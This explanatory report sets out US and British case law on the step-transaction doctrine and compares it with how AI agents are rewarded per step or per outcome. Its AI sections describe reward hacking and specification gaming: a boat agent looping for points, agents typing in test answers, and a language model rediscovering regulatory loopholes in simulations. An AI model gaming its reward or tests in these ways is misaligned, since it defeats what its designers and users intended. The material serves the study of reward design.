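# The step-transaction doctrine and judging an AI agent's steps as one whole

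## Why it matters whether steps are judged one by one or together

The step-transaction doctrine is a rule of United States tax law under which courts tax formally separate steps as one transaction when they are one in substance. Judges developed it because taxpayers had found that splitting a deal into stages could reduce their tax, even when everybody ended up owning the same things. People who train AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, face a similar choice. They can score each step or score the whole attempt once, and the choice affects what the agent learns to do.

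### Taxable events

The US income tax mostly applies to a rise in a person's wealth only when there is a "realization event". *A Disposition Standard of Realization* (2011) explains that this has always been so, and that the event is normally a sale or exchange of the property that has gone up in value. Someone who buys shares for $100 that rise to $500 owes nothing on the $400 gain until they sell. But shareholders owe tax on dividends whether they take the cash or reinvest it in more shares, as Tax Policy Center's *No Taxation Without Realization?* points out. According to *Realization Rule as a Legal Standard* (2024), the taxable event determines both when a taxpayer must report income and how much they must report.

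Congress has also exempted some events and given others special treatment. The federal regulation on gains from property, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), lists exceptions, including certain swaps of one insurance policy for another and certain exchanges of stock for stock in the same corporation. It also describes more favorable treatment for some gains on capital assets such as shares. The tax on a deal therefore depends on which events it involves, so two routes to the same result can be taxed differently.

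### Gregory v. Helvering

The classic example is a Supreme Court case from 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of a separate firm, Monitor Securities Corporation. By 1928 those shares were worth far more than they had cost, and Gregory wanted the profit for herself. Learned Hand, the appeals judge in the case, described how the direct route would have been taxed. United Mortgage would have sold the shares and paid tax on its gain. It would then have passed the money to Gregory as a dividend, on which she would have owed a surtax, an additional personal income tax.

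Gregory instead set up a new Delaware company, the Averill Corporation, on September 18. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory. On September 24 she dissolved Averill and received its only assets, the Monitor shares, which she immediately sold for $133,333.33. On her tax return she subtracted $57,325.45, part of the original cost of her United Mortgage stock, from the sale price and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, the head of the federal tax agency, replied that she had received a dividend, taxable at the full value of the shares. The difference in tax was about $10,000.

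Gregory had a serious argument, because her plan fitted the words of the statute. The Revenue Act of 1928 exempted stock that a shareholder received "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization". It defined a reorganization to include a corporation's transfer of part of its assets to another corporation, if the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United Mortgage had transferred part of its assets to Averill, and Gregory, its only stockholder, controlled Averill immediately afterwards. On that reading, she owed no tax when she received the Averill shares, and the Monitor shares she received when Averill was closed down were a liquidation payment, which the Act taxed on the gain over cost.

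The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, agreed with her. The Board reasoned that the purpose of the transfers did not matter, because Averill was a genuine corporation and the transfers had really happened. It also thought that a statute with such detailed definitions left little room for reading more into them.

The appeals court reversed that decision. Hand (1934), in *Helvering v. Gregory*, accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". But he thought that a sentence could mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganizations so that people in business could combine or divide their holdings without being taxed while their money stayed invested. It had assumed they would do this for business reasons, but Averill had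 no business.

The Supreme Court affirmed unanimously in January 1935, in an opinion by Justice George Sutherland. He set aside the tax motive and looked at what had happened. He found that Gregory had created a company to transfer one parcel of shares to herself, that it did nothing else, and that she then dissolved it. He called this "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization", and Gregory lost because it was not the kind of transaction Congress had exempted. He also wrote that a taxpayer's right to reduce or avoid tax "by means which the law permits, cannot be doubted", and that Gregory's wish to save tax would have made no difference if a real reorganization had taken place.

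The Commissioner had treated the steps in the middle as though they had never happened. Hand disagreed, because Averill existed in law and the transfer did give it ownership of the shares. In his view the steps were real but did not add up to a "reorganization". The Court did not use the phrase "step transaction" either, but later courts drew on the case in building the doctrine. They now choose among three tests for joining steps, based on binding commitments, how far the steps depend on one another, and the result the parties intended. Courts also developed the related economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to transactions with no real economic effect or no purpose besides tax. *Clarifying (or Is It Codifying?) the "Notably Abstruse"* recounts that the two doctrines complemented each other until 2010, when Congress wrote economic substance into the tax code and attached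 a heavier penalty to it.

### How rewards train an agent

Reinforcement learning is a method of training in which an agent acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and becomes more likely to act in ways that scored well. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) is an example. Together AI, a cloud computing company, and a research team named Agentica trained a coding agent on about 4,500 real programming tasks. At each step the agent faces a state, which is the current situation, including whatever its last tool returned. It then takes an action by using one of four tools, which let it run a command, search the code, edit a file or submit its work. The full record of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. When the attempt ends, the project's automated tests run on the changed code. The reward is 1 if the code passes all the selected tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

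To train the agent on these numbers, the trainers have it attempt the same task several times, eight in the case of DeepSWE. In the simplest version of the method, an algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the algorithm reinforces every action in a successful attempt in proportion to 0.75 and discourages every action in a failed one in proportion to 0.25. Over thousands of attempts, highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Because the algorithm uses only the score, it reinforces whatever earned the score, whether or not the designer intended it.

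DeepSWE gives each trajectory a single score that depends only on the final result. This is an outcome reward, whereas a process reward scores each step along the way. Suppose a designer wants a program that counts the days between two dates, and has five checks for it, four with ordinary pairs of dates and one with a leap day in between. The designer could give the agent one point each time it gets another check to pass, or one point at the end if the program passes all five.

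| What the agent does | Pay per passing check | Pay once for a working program |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a general method that works | 5 | 1 |
| Types in the four ordinary answers by hand | 4 | 0 |
| Writes a general method with a bug that breaks three checks | 2 | 0 |

If each check is rewarded separately, typing in the answers scores higher than an honest attempt that nearly works, and training will push the agent towards typing in answers until it finds something that scores higher. A single reward for the whole task removes that advantage but also loses a lot of information, because the near miss and the cheat both get zero. If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task.

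Together AI faced this choice with another of its coding models and decided not to give a reward of K/N when K of N tests passed. The company thought that a model rewarded this way might learn to print the answers to the public tests or solve only the easy cases. Strictly, a K/N reward is an outcome reward with several grades, because it comes at the end of the attempt, but it still gives credit for each test passed.

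Designers who reward an agent along the way usually do so because learning from a rare final score is slow, but they have known for some time that this can go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised the possibility that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes would make more of them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that steered a boat in the video game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and gave it points for hitting green blocks along the track, but it learned to go round in circles and hit the same blocks again and again. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. The risk still influences how people train agents. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes dealing with attempts full of tool errors by filtering the attempts the agent learned from, without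 adding a penalty for each error, partly to avoid reward hacking.

### The parallel and its limits

In both settings, someone assigns a number to each unit of conduct, and the person or system being judged has some control over the units. Gregory could decide which events her profit would pass through, and the boat could decide how many blocks to hit. Her six-day company and the boat's extra laps did none of the work the rule-makers had in mind, but both improved the total. Whether extra or smaller steps improve the total in a particular case depends on how the step scores combine. Judging the whole course of conduct together removes this kind of gain, but a court then has to decide where the whole begins and ends, and a trainer can no longer tell which steps helped.

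Sutherland's point about lawful tax saving also has a parallel in AI: a reinforcement learning agent is meant to pursue high reward, just as a taxpayer may legitimately try to keep taxes low. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. In both fields, the useful question is whether the conduct that met the rule's terms is the conduct the rule was intended for.

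Several writers have come close to this comparison. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likens a corporation whose lawyers find lawful ways round its taxes to an AI system that hacks its reward, and deserves the credit for the general tax parallel. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, supply something more formal. They describe a multinational's tax plan as a trajectory: the states record which companies exist, where they are and who holds a patent, and the actions add a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it. They score the plan as a whole,

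u(γ) = p(γ) − φ(γ),

where γ is the trajectory, p is the group's profit after tax and φ is the cost of setting the structure up. They then sampled many plans that did the same business in the same countries. If form made no difference to tax, all of these would have scored about the same. Some scored far higher, and the most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law on dealings with low-tax places such as Bermuda. The test is a neat one, since it detects exactly what troubled the judges in Gregory's case, a difference in tax between routes that are economically equivalent. It ran on a simplified model with a handful of countries, though, and the plans came from a search algorithm, so no reward was training an agent.

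In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that regulations are "structurally similar to reward functions". They trained a language model in 72 simulated settings, where it proposed strategies and received a reward for the outcome. In 32 of these they reconstructed real rules as they stood before officials closed known loopholes. The model rediscovered 61% of those loopholes without being told to look for any. In a setting on airline fares, it recommended "hidden city" tickets, in which a traveller buys a longer journey because it is cheaper and leaves at the connection. Liu and colleagues also note that an agent's plan may become harmful only once several individually permissible actions are combined, which is very nearly the reasoning behind the step-transaction doctrine. Software simulated the institutions and another language model decided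 what counted as a rediscovery, so the 61% figure is better evidence that reward training can lead a model to exploit loopholes than of how often this would succeed in real life.

*can we rely on law*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists the principle of substance over form among the tools that legal systems could use against loopholes found by AI. *Timing Is Everything* (Di Giandomenico and Alarie, 2022) used machine learning to study how the choice of time frame affected the result of one step-transaction case. Nobody seems to have applied the doctrine itself to reward design before this report, and the analogy holds only in part.

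The analogy is weakest on what a judgment does. Gregory knew the statute and planned her deal around it, and the courts judged the deal after she had finished. Their ruling changed her tax bill, but it did not undo the sale of the Monitor shares or change Gregory herself. A reward in training helps shape the agent, and so affects what it does next. Training can fit an agent to a scoring rule that the agent doesn't know, and the boat presumably had no plan that a judge could have asked about. Legal tests that depend on what somebody intended at the outset are therefore hard to apply to such agents. The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiments are closer to taxpayers in this respect, because they could read both the regulation and the scoring criteria.

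A mistake also spreads further in training than in court. Gregory and the Commissioner could each appeal, and an error in her case would have affected them first. A mistaken reward applies to every attempt in training, without a hearing, and its effects remain in the agent afterwards.

The contrast weakens over time because courts also shape later conduct, as tax advisers read judgments and draft the next plan accordingly. Liu and colleagues simulated something similar by adding a new rule each time the model's strategy succeeded. In five of their settings, they continued for 100 rounds. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, and many of the later strategies used the old mechanism while appearing to comply better with the wording of the new rules.

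## The three tests for joining steps, and what courts may do once steps are joined

Evelyn Gregory completed her plan within a week, and no step in it had any use apart from the others. Most deals are less simple. Months or years can separate the steps, each step may have its own business reason, and the last may depend on a stock price that nobody could predict at the start. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987), a case about the sale of hamburger restaurants, Judge Simpson ranked the three tests for joining such steps by how broadly they apply. He noted that no single test is universally accepted, and judges often work through all three.

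The government is usually the party that wants to join the steps, but a taxpayer may want this too. In all the cases that courts now cite for the three tests, the taxpayers stood to pay less tax if their steps counted as one.

### Binding commitment

Under the narrowest test, a court joins two steps only if the taxpayer was already legally bound to take the later step when taking the first. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Gordon et ux* (1968), which concerned a telephone company that split in two. In 1961 Pacific Telephone & Telegraph, a subsidiary of AT&T, moved its business in Oregon, Washington and Idaho into a new company, Pacific Northwest Bell. It then gave its shareholders rights to buy the new company's shares for less than they were worth. The Gordons, who held a small stake in Pacific, used 1,536 rights and $4,096 to buy 256 shares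 at $16 each, on a day when the shares were trading at about $26. Such a bargain normally counts as a dividend, so the Commissioner of Internal Revenue said the couple had income of about $10 a share.

The Gordons relied on an exemption for companies that divide. It applied only if the parent distributed all its stock in the new company, or enough to give up control, which the statute set at 80%. The 1961 rights covered only about 57%. In June 1963, Pacific offered its shareholders the remaining 43% in much the same way, and the Gordons argued that the two offerings together met the requirement. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court did not. Justice Harlan wrote that an early transfer could count as part of a larger one only if the company was under "a binding commitment to take the later steps". Pacific had told shareholders in 1961 that it expected to offer the rest within about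 three years, but had not promised to sell any particular amount at any particular time or price.

Harlan's reason was that income tax is annual. The Gordons had to file a return for 1961, and he thought their tax for that year could not stay open indefinitely while everyone waited to see what Pacific would do. He wanted the character of the first step to be clear when it happened, though he did not require every step to fall in the same tax year.

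The test offers certainty because a court can usually apply it by reading the contract, but this also makes it easy to avoid. In *King Enter. Inc. v. U.S* (1969), the U.S. Court of Claims observed that taxpayers could win "virtual exemption from the doctrine merely by refraining from such commitments". Parties who trust each other, or who both benefit from finishing, have little need for a contract that requires it. The court concluded that the step-transaction doctrine would be a "dead letter" if it covered only people who were committed to completing the remaining steps. It read *Gordon* as a ruling about corporate divisions and the 80% requirement, and saw no sign that the Supreme Court had meant it as a test for tax law in general.

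### Interdependence

Under the interdependence test, a court asks whether the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones. The usual wording comes from a 1938 study by Randolph Paul and Philip Zimet, who asked whether the legal relations created by one step would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series". The test does not require a contract, but the court must imagine the deal stopping halfway and decide whether anybody would have wanted what they then had.

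*Redding v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1980), decided by the Seventh Circuit (the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin), shows how that works. The Indianapolis Water Company owned a subsidiary, Shorewood, which held most of the waterfront land around the company's reservoirs and wanted to develop it. The state regulator thought a utility should not be in property development and suggested separating the two companies. In January 1971 the Water Company gave its shareholders warrants, which are tradable options to buy stock. A holder could use two warrants and $5 to buy one Shorewood share, which was worth more than $5. The warrants expired after 15 days and traded at $0.39 to $1.05 each until then.

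The Reddings used all of their warrants and claimed the same exemption the Gordons had wanted. The exemption covered distributions of stock, and a warrant is not stock. They therefore asked the court to join the issue of the warrants with the later issue of the shares and treat the whole as a distribution of stock. The Tax Court agreed, and described the warrants as a brief transitory phase in the separation of the two companies.

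The appeals court reversed. Judge Cudahy found that the warrants would have been far from fruitless if the shareholders had never used them. Shareholders could sell them for cash, and underwriters had agreed to buy any leftover shares, so the Water Company would have raised its money and parted with its stock anyway. The Reddings also failed the end-result test. If the company had only wanted its shareholders to own Shorewood, it could have given them the shares. It used warrants because it also wanted new capital, which it was content to raise from outsiders. The court treated the lack of a binding commitment as one factor to weigh. The offerings in *Gordon* had fallen in different tax years, while this whole episode took a few weeks.

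The warrants did not merge into the larger deal because they had what Cudahy called "independent economic significance". More generally, the more a step is worth to somebody by itself, the weaker the case for treating it as part of a larger transaction, even if the step lasts only briefly.

### End result

The end-result test is the broadest of the three. A court joins the steps if the parties intended them from the outset as parts of a single transaction, whether or not anybody had a duty to complete it. Despite its name, the test differs from an outcome reward in AI training, which depends on how an attempt turned out rather than on what was intended at the start.

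The standard statement of the test comes from the case of King Enterprises, a coffee roaster called Fleetwood at the time of the deal. It was one of 11 shareholders in Tenco, which supplied them with instant coffee. On September 3, 1959, the shareholders agreed to sell Tenco to Minute Maid, the orange juice company, for $3 million in cash, $2.55 million in promissory notes and Minute Maid shares valued at about $5.77 million. In December, Minute Maid's directors approved a plan to merge Tenco and three other subsidiaries into the parent company, and the Tenco merger was complete by May 2, 1960.

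If the sale stood alone, King owed capital gains tax on its profit, counting the cash, notes and shares it had received. If the sale and the merger were one transaction, it was a reorganization, and King could receive the Minute Maid shares tax-free and treat the cash and notes as a dividend, of which a corporate shareholder could deduct 85%. King asked the court to join the steps. The government, citing *Gordon*, replied that the September contract had not obliged Minute Maid to merge with Tenco.

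After setting *Gordon* aside, the Court of Claims had to decide what Minute Maid had intended in September. No document or witness showed that, before the contract, Minute Maid had an express plan to merge Tenco, but the judges inferred one, choosing to "lean heavily on the logic of tell-tale facts and lightly on chameleon words". Minute Maid's general counsel had wanted to merge the existing subsidiaries to save money, and had discussed it with the company's president before the deal. Merging Tenco would cut about $50,000 in duplicated costs. It would also raise the value at which Minute Maid held Tenco's assets for tax purposes, by an estimated $750,000 for the foreign stock alone. The judges could not believe that experienced businessmen had overlooked all this.

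This avoids the weakness of the binding-commitment test, since parties can no longer keep steps separate just by leaving a promise out of the contract. The standard objection is that it makes planning uncertain. On the day of signing, a seller can check whether the contract contains an obligation, but not what a judge will infer years later from memos, meetings and the other side's behaviour. In *King*, for example, the taxpayer won, but the tax it owed on its own sale depended on plans inside Minute Maid, which it did not control. Simpson acknowledged the objection in *Penrod*, but answered that the test is flexible and ties the tax to what the parties were really doing instead of the forms they had picked.

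He also doubted that there were really three tests. He reasoned that a court may have to work out what the participants hoped to achieve in order to tell whether a step had a point of its own, and so "the interdependence test is a variation of the end result test". This is true of many cases but slightly overstated. In the Paul and Zimet version, the court relies on a reasonable reading of objective facts, and in *Redding* the court relied heavily on the market price of the warrants and the underwriters' contract. The warrants were selling for a dollar, which showed they were worth having without any inquiry into what the shareholders intended.

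### Two sales to McDonald's

Two purchases by McDonald's, about two years apart, come close to a controlled comparison. Each time, McDonald's bought out a group of franchise owners with its own shares, and the owners sold nearly all of those shares within nine months.

The legal question was also the same. When a company's owners exchange their shares for shares in the company that buys it, tax law can treat the exchange as a reorganization and postpone the tax, because their money stays invested. Courts therefore require "continuity of interest", which means the sellers must keep a substantial stake in the combined business. Sellers who take shares meet this requirement on the day of the merger. But if a court joins the merger to a later sale of those shares, the sellers have in effect received cash, and the merger becomes an ordinary taxable purchase.

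| | Garb-Stern group | Penrod group |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | April 1, 1973 | May 15, 1975 |
| McDonald's shares received | 361,235 | 106,464 |
| Share price before the sale | Fell from $60 to $52 in June 1973, then recovered | About $44 in mid-August 1975, $58 on November 11 |
| Sale | October 3, 1973: all but 100 shares, at more than $71 | January 12, 1976: about 90% of the shares, at about $60 |
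| Side that wanted the steps joined | McDonald's subsidiaries | The tax authority |
| Final result | Joined (1982) | Kept apart (1987) |

Melvin Garb, Harold Stern and Lewis Imerman had built one restaurant in Saginaw, Michigan, into a chain across several states. By 1972 they had fallen out with McDonald's, which was willing to pay a premium of $1 million to $2 million to buy them out. They wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in shares so that it could use an accounting method called pooling of interests. Under that method a buyer carries the acquired assets at their old book values, which keeps later depreciation charges low and reported profits high. As a compromise, McDonald's proposed that the group take shares, which it would include in a public offering planned for June 1973. The offering mattered because US securities law limited the group's ability to sell the shares to the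 public until McDonald's registered them.

The U.S. Tax Court (1981), which first heard the case as *McDonald's of Zion*, listed nine facts showing that the group had always meant to sell. One was a letter of March 12, 1973, in which the group's lawyer called it "imperative" to close the deal in time for the June offering. Lawyers then worked round the clock to finish by April 1. When a critical report on McDonald's stock drove the price down in June, the group did not try to withdraw its shares, and McDonald's postponed the offering. The group signed up again for the October offering. By signing up, its members risked losing their one right to demand a registration, and Judge Hall thought no one undecided about selling would take that risk.

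Hall found a "direct and unwavering intent" to sell, but still treated the merger and the sale as separate steps. The merger did not oblige the group to sell, so in her view the two transactions were independent. She thought the doctrine should serve the rule at issue, and that continuity of interest was meant to keep the sellers' investment at risk after the merger. Sellers who are free to keep their shares or sell them still carry that risk. She contrasted an earlier case, *Heintz* (1955), in which the buyers had promised the sellers that their shares would be sold within 30 days. Those sellers had no real choice, and the shares amounted to a delayed payment.

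In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R* (1982), the Seventh Circuit reversed her decision. As the U.S. Tax Court later recounted in *Penrod*, the appeals judges thought the group's conduct satisfied all three tests. They had "little doubt" that the purpose of every step was to cash the group out. On interdependence, they concluded that the merger certainly would not have happened without the arrangements that let the group sell. They conceded that there was no binding commitment, but thought the facts met "the spirit, if not the letter" of that test. They also criticized Hall for calling her test interdependence while applying it as though it required a contract.

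So within six years the Tax Court treated the middle test first as close to the binding commitment test and then, in *Penrod*, as a version of the end result test. Planners can't rely on it much when its meaning can shift that far in either direction.

McDonald's benefited when the merger was not treated as tax-free. A company that buys assets in a taxable purchase depreciates them from the price it paid, but in a reorganization it inherits the sellers' old and usually lower value. McDonald's had put its cost at $29,029,000, spread this across the restaurants, and passed the restaurants to subsidiaries. For 27 of the subsidiaries, the difference in 1973 tax came to $566,403. McDonald's had reported the same deal to its investors as a pooling of interests, the accounting treatment for two businesses whose owners carry on together.

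Jack Penrod joined McDonald's as a grill man in 1961, and by 1975 he, his brothers Bob and Chuck, and their brother-in-law Ron Peeples had 16 restaurants in South Florida. In their case, McDonald's made the first approach, in February 1975, and it offered shares for the same accounting reason as before. Jack never asked for cash. The other three hoped to get their own franchises from McDonald's and kept working for it after the merger. The group's lawyer negotiated a right to demand registration, as he did in every such deal, though the Penrods hadn't asked for it. They could have used that right from mid-August 1975 but did not do so until November 11.

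The Commissioner argued that Jack had always intended to sell his McDonald's shares to pay for a rival chain called Wuv's. Jack had been planning the chain since 1974 and incorporated it on May 16, 1975, the day after the merger closed. Simpson was not persuaded. Jack had worked out that he could open 30 restaurants with $1.5 million of his own funds, and in October he arranged a $2 million line of credit. His controller told the bank that Jack would sell enough McDonald's stock to repay $1 million of existing debts and the tax on the sale, and would keep about $2 million worth as security. Relations with McDonald's had also worsened. Its managers had told Bob to stay away from the restaurants, and on October 6, just before the bank agreed to lend, he received a letter that dismissed him for his part in the rival chain and withdrew the promise of a franchise.

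Simpson concluded that the Penrods had meant to keep the shares when they received them and had changed their minds because of later events. Given that finding, the steps were neither interdependent nor parts of a plan to cash out. There was also no binding commitment, and he left open whether its absence alone would have decided the case. The Commissioner had claimed a further $482,808.43 from Bob Penrod for 1975 alone. The family members had held most of the restaurant stock for less than six months, so with a taxable sale in May 1975 they would also have lost the lower rate for long-term gains on that stock.

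The two cases are good evidence that intention can distinguish deals with nearly the same outward form, though the comparison is less clear-cut than it looks. The price history doesn't settle what the Penrods intended, because people who always meant to sell, but not at $44, would also have waited from August until November. Simpson admitted that he did not know why they had waited, and he relied partly on the testimony of people with a great deal of tax at stake. The Garb-Stern group left much clearer evidence of its intent because it had to bargain for its cash. Sellers who never mentioned their plan to sell would leave a record more like the Penrods'.

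The tax authority also argued opposite positions in the two cases. It defended the first merger as a genuine reorganization and attacked the second as a disguised sale, and each position produced more tax from the taxpayer in that case. This shows that joining steps doesn't inherently favour the government.

New Treasury regulations settled this dispute in 1998 by changing the continuity-of-interest rule, effectively overruling both decisions. The question is now mainly what the buyer and its affiliates pay, and sellers may generally resell their shares to unrelated people without disqualifying the merger as a tax-free reorganization. The Commissioner had made a similar argument to Judge Hall, that the group's own later sale should not count unless McDonald's was a party to it. Because the new rule stated more clearly what had to continue, courts no longer needed to determine what the sellers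 had intended.

### What a court may put in place of the steps

Once a court has joined several steps, it must decide what transaction they form. The Tax Court has described a taxpayer who wants to get from A to D and stops at B and C only to reduce the tax. A court may ignore B and C, or reorder them, and tax the journey as if the taxpayer had gone straight to D. It generally may not add a stop that the taxpayer never made.

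In the Garb-Stern case, the court disregarded the six months in which the group held shares and treated its members as if they had been paid in cash. Even this treatment is partly fictional, since the cash came from investors in the public offering and not from McDonald's.

The U.S. Tax Court's *Esmark, Inc., et al. v. Comm* (1988) concerned a much bolder rewriting. Esmark was a holding company best known for Swift, a meat and food business, but it also had valuable oil interests. Its managers thought the stock market undervalued it. Its shares closed at $25.50 on April 24, 1980, when investment bankers valued its separate assets at $55 to $71 a share. The managers decided to dispose of the energy business and buy back about half of Esmark's shares.

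If Esmark had sold its energy business for cash, it would have owed tax on a very large gain. At the time, though, a company could in some circumstances use a subsidiary's stock to buy back its own shares without paying tax on the subsidiary's rise in value, so Esmark told bidders it would prefer a swap. Mobil, the winning bidder, offered Esmark's public shareholders $60 a share and completed its purchase of 11,918,333 shares, about 54% of the total, on October 3, 1980. Later that day it gave the shares to Esmark in exchange for 97.5% of Vickers, the subsidiary that held the oil company Mobil wanted.

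The Commissioner argued that in substance Esmark had sold Vickers to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares, which would have made a gain of $452,681,864 taxable. Considerable evidence supported this view, including that Mobil did not want to be an Esmark shareholder and was one for only a few hours. Judge Cohen also found that tax savings were the most important reason for the deal's format. But both sides agreed that the deal met all of the statute's literal requirements.

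Esmark won. Cohen pointed out that Esmark had never received any of Mobil's money and had paid none to its public shareholders, who had each decided for themselves whether to sell. Its ownership had shrunk by more than half, and it had left the energy business. The Commissioner's version required Esmark to make a cash sale and a cash buy-back, and it had made neither. The court objected that this invented new steps instead of combining the existing ones.

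The court also compared the available routes. Esmark could have given Vickers stock to its shareholders in return for their shares, and they could then have sold it to Mobil. It could have sold Vickers for cash and used the money to buy back shares, or it could do what it did. Each route took two steps and left Esmark, its shareholders and Mobil in the same relative positions. Since none was more direct than the others, Esmark was free to choose the one with the least tax. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 1989, after Congress had abolished the rule that made the saving possible.

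The ban on invented steps is less firm than it sounds. In *Idol* (1962), a buyer wanted some of the assets of a company owned entirely by one man, Idol, who needed cash. Idol sold the buyer some of his shares, and the company then took them back in exchange for the assets. The Tax Court taxed this as a sale of assets by the company followed by a dividend to Idol, although neither had formally taken place. Cohen distinguished *Idol* from *Esmark* on the ground that Idol's share sale had changed nothing, because he owned the whole company before and after, while in *Esmark* thousands of people had really sold their shares. Courts seem to have more freedom to substitute events when the actual steps left the parties' positions as they were.

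Taxpayers may choose how to structure a deal, but they must usually accept the tax on the structure they choose. The Reddings argued that the Water Company could have reached the same result by other methods that arguably qualified for the exemption. The Seventh Circuit said this did not help them, because the Commissioner may tax a deal in the form the taxpayers gave it.

The doctrine can also stop the government from cutting one transaction into pieces, as it did in *Commissioner v. Clark* (1989). Donald Clark exchanged all the shares of his company for shares in the buyer plus $3.25 million in cash. The Commissioner wanted to tax the cash as a dividend, as though Clark's own company had paid it just before the merger. The Supreme Court refused to separate the payment from the merger, so Clark paid tax at the lower rate for capital gains.

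### Proposals to replace the tests

Grossberg (2018), in *Attacking Tax Shelters*, argues that the three tests have serious conceptual problems and that courts should replace them with two objective ones. For deals between unrelated parties, courts would apply the law of offer and acceptance, which judges already use to decide what a contract includes. For deals between related parties, they would look at economic reality. The division makes sense because unrelated parties usually write down what they expect from each other, while related parties, such as a parent company and its subsidiary, can include in or omit from a contract whatever suits their tax plan. Grossberg would also let taxpayers invoke the doctrine openly in deals with unrelated parties, as King did.

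The first of these tests probably would not have settled the Garb-Stern case. Judge Hall found that McDonald's was "totally indifferent" to whether the group kept its shares, which suggests that the sale was not part of the bargain. But the group's written offer was conditional on access to the June offering, and McDonald's accepted it. A judge using contract principles would still have to decide whether the parties had agreed on a sale or only on a chance to sell, and the two courts disagreed on nearly the same question. The argument would be more about letters and drafts and less about states of mind, which would make planning a deal somewhat easier.

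Yoram Keinan, whose work Grossberg cites, has proposed that Congress write the doctrine into the tax code, as it did with economic substance in 2010. The 2010 statute did not make the step-transaction doctrine redundant, because a court must decide which steps make up a transaction before it can decide whether the transaction had any economic substance. Grossberg notes that courts sometimes use the step-transaction doctrine to do this without saying so. The choice of steps can decide the case, since a plan may contain several ordinary business steps and one that exists only for tax. The telecoms company Liberty Global later fought the government over which steps made up its transaction.

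## Where one transaction ends: the British cases and Liberty Global

A court's unit of judgement is the conduct it treats as a single whole. British judges argued for decades about how to set that unit, mostly about how firmly a taxpayer must have planned the later steps before a court may join them to the first. In 2026 an American appeals court had to decide which steps of a Liberty Global plan to judge together, with a gain of $2.4 billion at stake.

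### Ramsay and Furniss v Dawson

For much of the twentieth century, British courts decided the tax on each step according to its legal form. In the leading case, from 1936, the Duke of Westminster had promised by deed to make regular payments to his gardener and other staff. He could deduct payments under a deed but not wages. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to treat the payments as wages, so the Duke won. Lord Tomlin said that people are entitled to arrange their affairs to reduce their tax. Judge Hand had written much the same in Gregory's case two years earlier, but Gregory lost.

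By the 1970s, specialists were selling schemes that relied on this approach. W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of £187,977 from a sale and leaseback, and it bought a scheme to produce a loss that would offset it. Lord Wilberforce explained in the judgment, reproduced on the legal database Judy Legal, that the customer only had to name a figure. The promoters put it into a ready-made plan with its own documents, payments and timetable.

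Ramsay bought the shares of a company and made it two equal loans, both at 11% interest. The terms allowed Ramsay, once only, to raise the interest on one loan if it cut the interest on the other by the same amount. Ramsay moved all the interest onto one loan, which became much more valuable, and sold that loan at a profit. The scheme's promoters believed the profit was exempt, because the tax on gains did not usually apply to simple debts. The change also made the company worth less, so Ramsay's shares fell by about as much as the loan had risen, and Ramsay claimed the fall as a loss. Apart from the promoters' fees and expenses, Ramsay was as well off at the end as at the beginning.

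In *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981), the House of Lords considered a scheme in which every document was genuine and Ramsay really had lost money on its shares, if a court looked only at those. Lord Wilberforce held that judges were not "bound to consider individually each separate step" of a transaction that the parties meant to carry through as a whole. He described the loan and the shares as short-lived assets that cancelled each other out. A loss that appeared at one stage of such a process and disappeared at another was not the kind of loss Parliament had in mind.

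Ramsay's scheme was easy to judge as a whole because it ended almost where it began. The lower courts therefore tried to confine the ruling to schemes that cancel themselves out, a reading the next case tested.

The Dawson family had agreed a price with a buyer, Wood Bastow, for the shares in their two family companies. If they had sold directly, they would have owed tax on their gain. According to *Furniss v Dawson*, a short summary by the accountancy body ACCA, they instead exchanged their shares for shares in Greenjacket, an Isle of Man company, which then sold the family companies to Wood Bastow. Tax law treated the exchange as a kind of reorganization and did not tax it. Greenjacket made no gain, since it sold the shares for what it had just given for them. The family would pay tax only when they sold their Greenjacket shares, perhaps many years later.

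The steps did not cancel out here, because Greenjacket continued to exist and kept the money. The High Court judge thought the scheme had "enduring legal consequences". The tax authority lost at every stage until the House of Lords ruled for it unanimously in *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984). Lord Fraser said that the tax on a pre-planned series of steps generally depends on the result of the whole series, whether or not the steps cancel out. On that view, the Dawsons had sold their shares to Wood Bastow for cash. Lord Roskill complained that the Duke of Westminster's case had influenced tax law for too long.

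The case summary *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v Dawson* quotes two conditions set by Lord Brightman. There must be a pre-planned series of steps, which the British judges call a composite transaction, and it must contain inserted steps that have no business purpose apart from avoiding tax. The first condition determines which steps a court treats as one transaction, and the second determines which of those steps it may disregard. Even if the series has a genuine commercial aim, as the Dawsons' sale did, that aim does not protect a step that contributes nothing to it.

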